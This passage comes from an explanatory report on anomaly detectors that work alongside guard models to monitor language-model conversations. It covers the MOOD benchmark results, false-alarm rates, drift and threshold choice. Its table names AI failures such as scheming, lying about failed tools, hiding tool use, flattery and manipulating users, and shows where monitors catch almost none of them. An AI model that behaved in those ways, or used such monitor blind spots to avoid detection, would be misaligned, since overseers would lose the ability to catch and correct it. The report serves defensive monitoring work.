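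In the million-run example, the Gemma detector would catch 99 of the 100 anomalies and raise about 148,000 false alarms, so roughly one normal prompt in seven would get the fallback message. Much of this false-alarm rate comes from the 10% target. An operator could lower the target, but 200 trusted examples limit how far. Even a threshold set at the highest of the 200 trusted scores would flag about 0.5% of later normal prompts on average, or 5,000 in a million.

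### Failures left out of training

An operator would normally use an anomaly detector alongside other monitors. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such a detector adds to a guard model, a classifier trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe. Existing guard models were trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find one that is new to them, so the researchers trained their own. They used about 85,000 conversations, with prompts from Bai and colleagues' dataset, and left out seven kinds of failure. They call the benchmark MOOD, for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution".

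They fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer activations on safe training conversations and used Mahalanobis distance from it as one anomaly score. Another score was perplexity, which measures how improbable a conversation is under a language model trained on the safe ones. They added a multiple of the anomaly score to the guard's score, choosing the largest multiple that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. They therefore tuned nothing on the seven new failures.

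The table shows the share of each failure caught with Gemma 2 9B, at thresholds that flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations. The last row gives the averages of the seven rows above it.

| Failure | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
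| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages of 38.8%, 44.8% and 45.7%. Those figures match their results only if one also counts familiar unsafe conversations, and every version caught about 91% of those. The gain from anomaly detection is similar either way. Adding anomaly detection also helped about as much as using a much larger guard. By their averages, a guard based on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 caught 36.7% with both anomaly scores, while the 32-billion-parameter version caught 36.0% without them.

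The guard's training may explain why some failures went undetected. A guard that has learned to represent little besides safety may discard the differences an anomaly detector needs. In the largest Qwen model, activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Mahalanobis distance gave larger relative gains on failures whose activations lay away from this line.

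Adding Mahalanobis distance helped least at the strictest threshold. It raised average detection from 44.1% to 56.3% at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%. The researchers had chosen its weight for a rate of 1%, so another weight might do better. Still, detecting rare anomalies requires false-positive rates far below 0.5%. The researchers also ran the guard on finished conversations, so the results apply to failures visible in a transcript, not to hidden processes behind ordinary replies.

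### When normal activity drifts

These false-positive rates apply to normal examples like the ones used to set the threshold. Suppose normal scores are Gaussian and later drift upwards by one standard deviation. A threshold that flagged 1% of normal runs before the drift would then flag 9.2%, and one that flagged 0.008% would flag about 0.28%, which is 35 times as many. Drift therefore increases false alarms by a larger factor at the strict thresholds that rare anomalies require.

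A new language can cause much larger errors. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance. If 2% of a million normal runs were in Swahili, the guard with Mahalanobis distance would raise about 29,500 false alarms instead of 10,000.

New subjects and tasks have a similar effect. Min and colleagues found that a threshold set on general instructions did not work for emails or coding questions, so they had to recalibrate it for each. Chen and colleagues' autoencoder detector had the same problem with new kinds of harmless text.

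Longer prompts may cause misses as well as false alarms. A perplexity score averages over all tokens, so one false sentence about a failed tool hardly changes the score of a long conversation. But length did not seem to explain Min and colleagues' results on prompt injection, because in all their settings the injections that added the most text tended to raise the score less.

A model update causes a different kind of drift. The same prompt now produces different activations, so the old mean and covariance no longer describe the running model. An operator can run the trusted prompts through the new model and refit the detector, but someone must also recheck that the new model handles those prompts normally. Otherwise, activations from an abnormal mechanism introduced by the update could become part of the trusted set.

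### Harmless novelty and harmful mechanisms

Better measurement cannot remove all of these false alarms, because harmless runs can also use processes absent from the trusted set. Suppose that, in a million runs, 100 use a harmful new process and 1,000 use a harmless new one, such as a method for solving a new kind of puzzle. A detector that flagged every run with a new process and no others would raise 1,100 alarms. Only about 9% of them would be for harmful processes, and the detector's score would not distinguish these from the rest.

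Telling harmful anomalies from harmless ones requires some other knowledge of what is harmful. One could raise an alarm only when a guard model also flags a problem. That would have removed the Swahili false alarms, but it would also suppress alarms for failures the guard misses, and catching those failures is the reason to add an anomaly detector.

Feng and colleagues suggest that developers check unfamiliar conversations and add the harmless ones to the detector's training data. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations cut the share of Swahili flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average detection stayed at 44.8%. This is encouraging for developers who can recognise the new kind of text and confirm that it is harmless.

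Adding examples also makes the detector less sensitive in the directions where they differ from the other trusted examples. Suppose 10,000 trusted examples have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and Swahili text lies 100 away from their mean. Adding 20 Swahili examples raises the standard deviation to about 4.6, which puts Swahili text about 22 standard deviations from the mean instead of 100. But a harmful process that moved an activation by 10 in the same direction would drop from 10 standard deviations to about 2. Feng and colleagues measured detection on the seven failure sets, so their result doesn't show whether the detector would still flag a harmful conversation in Swahili.

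### Setting a threshold

Operators should set the threshold according to how many false alarms they can check. Suppose a team can check about 200 per million runs. The false-positive rate then has to be 0.02%, and the detector with an AUROC of 0.987 would catch about 35 of the 100 anomalies. If that is too few, the team needs a better detector or more reviewers, because lowering the threshold would raise more false alarms than the team can check.

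To set that threshold, the operator needs many normal runs that were not used to fit the detector, since scores on fitting data are too low. MOOD's 2,160 safe conversations are enough to set a rough 1% threshold, which about 22 of them would exceed. Fewer than one would be expected to exceed a 0.02% threshold. With 50,000 normal runs, about ten would exceed the 0.02% threshold, and chance alone would still make the estimated rate uncertain by about a third. The runs also have to come from current use of the current model and include new languages and tasks in their real proportions.

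Rare anomalies make drift easier to notice. When almost every alarm is false, the share of runs flagged is close to the false-positive rate, so an operator can track that rate without labels. If the flagged share rises from 0.02% to 0.1%, normal use has probably changed, or anomalies have become much more common. Someone should inspect a sample of flagged runs before moving the threshold, because automatic recalibration would hide an increase in anomalies.

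The right threshold also depends on what an alarm triggers. Blocking a reply harms a user whenever the detector is wrong, whereas saving a run for later study does little harm. An alarm can also trigger a slower check, as Keenan and colleagues suggest. In the original example, suppose a second detector also catches 80% of anomalies and flags 1% of normal runs, with errors independent of the first detector's. Applying it to the 10,079 alarms would leave 64 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so 39% would be true. Two detectors that both react to unfamiliar text would do much worse, because a harmless conversation in Swahili could set off both.
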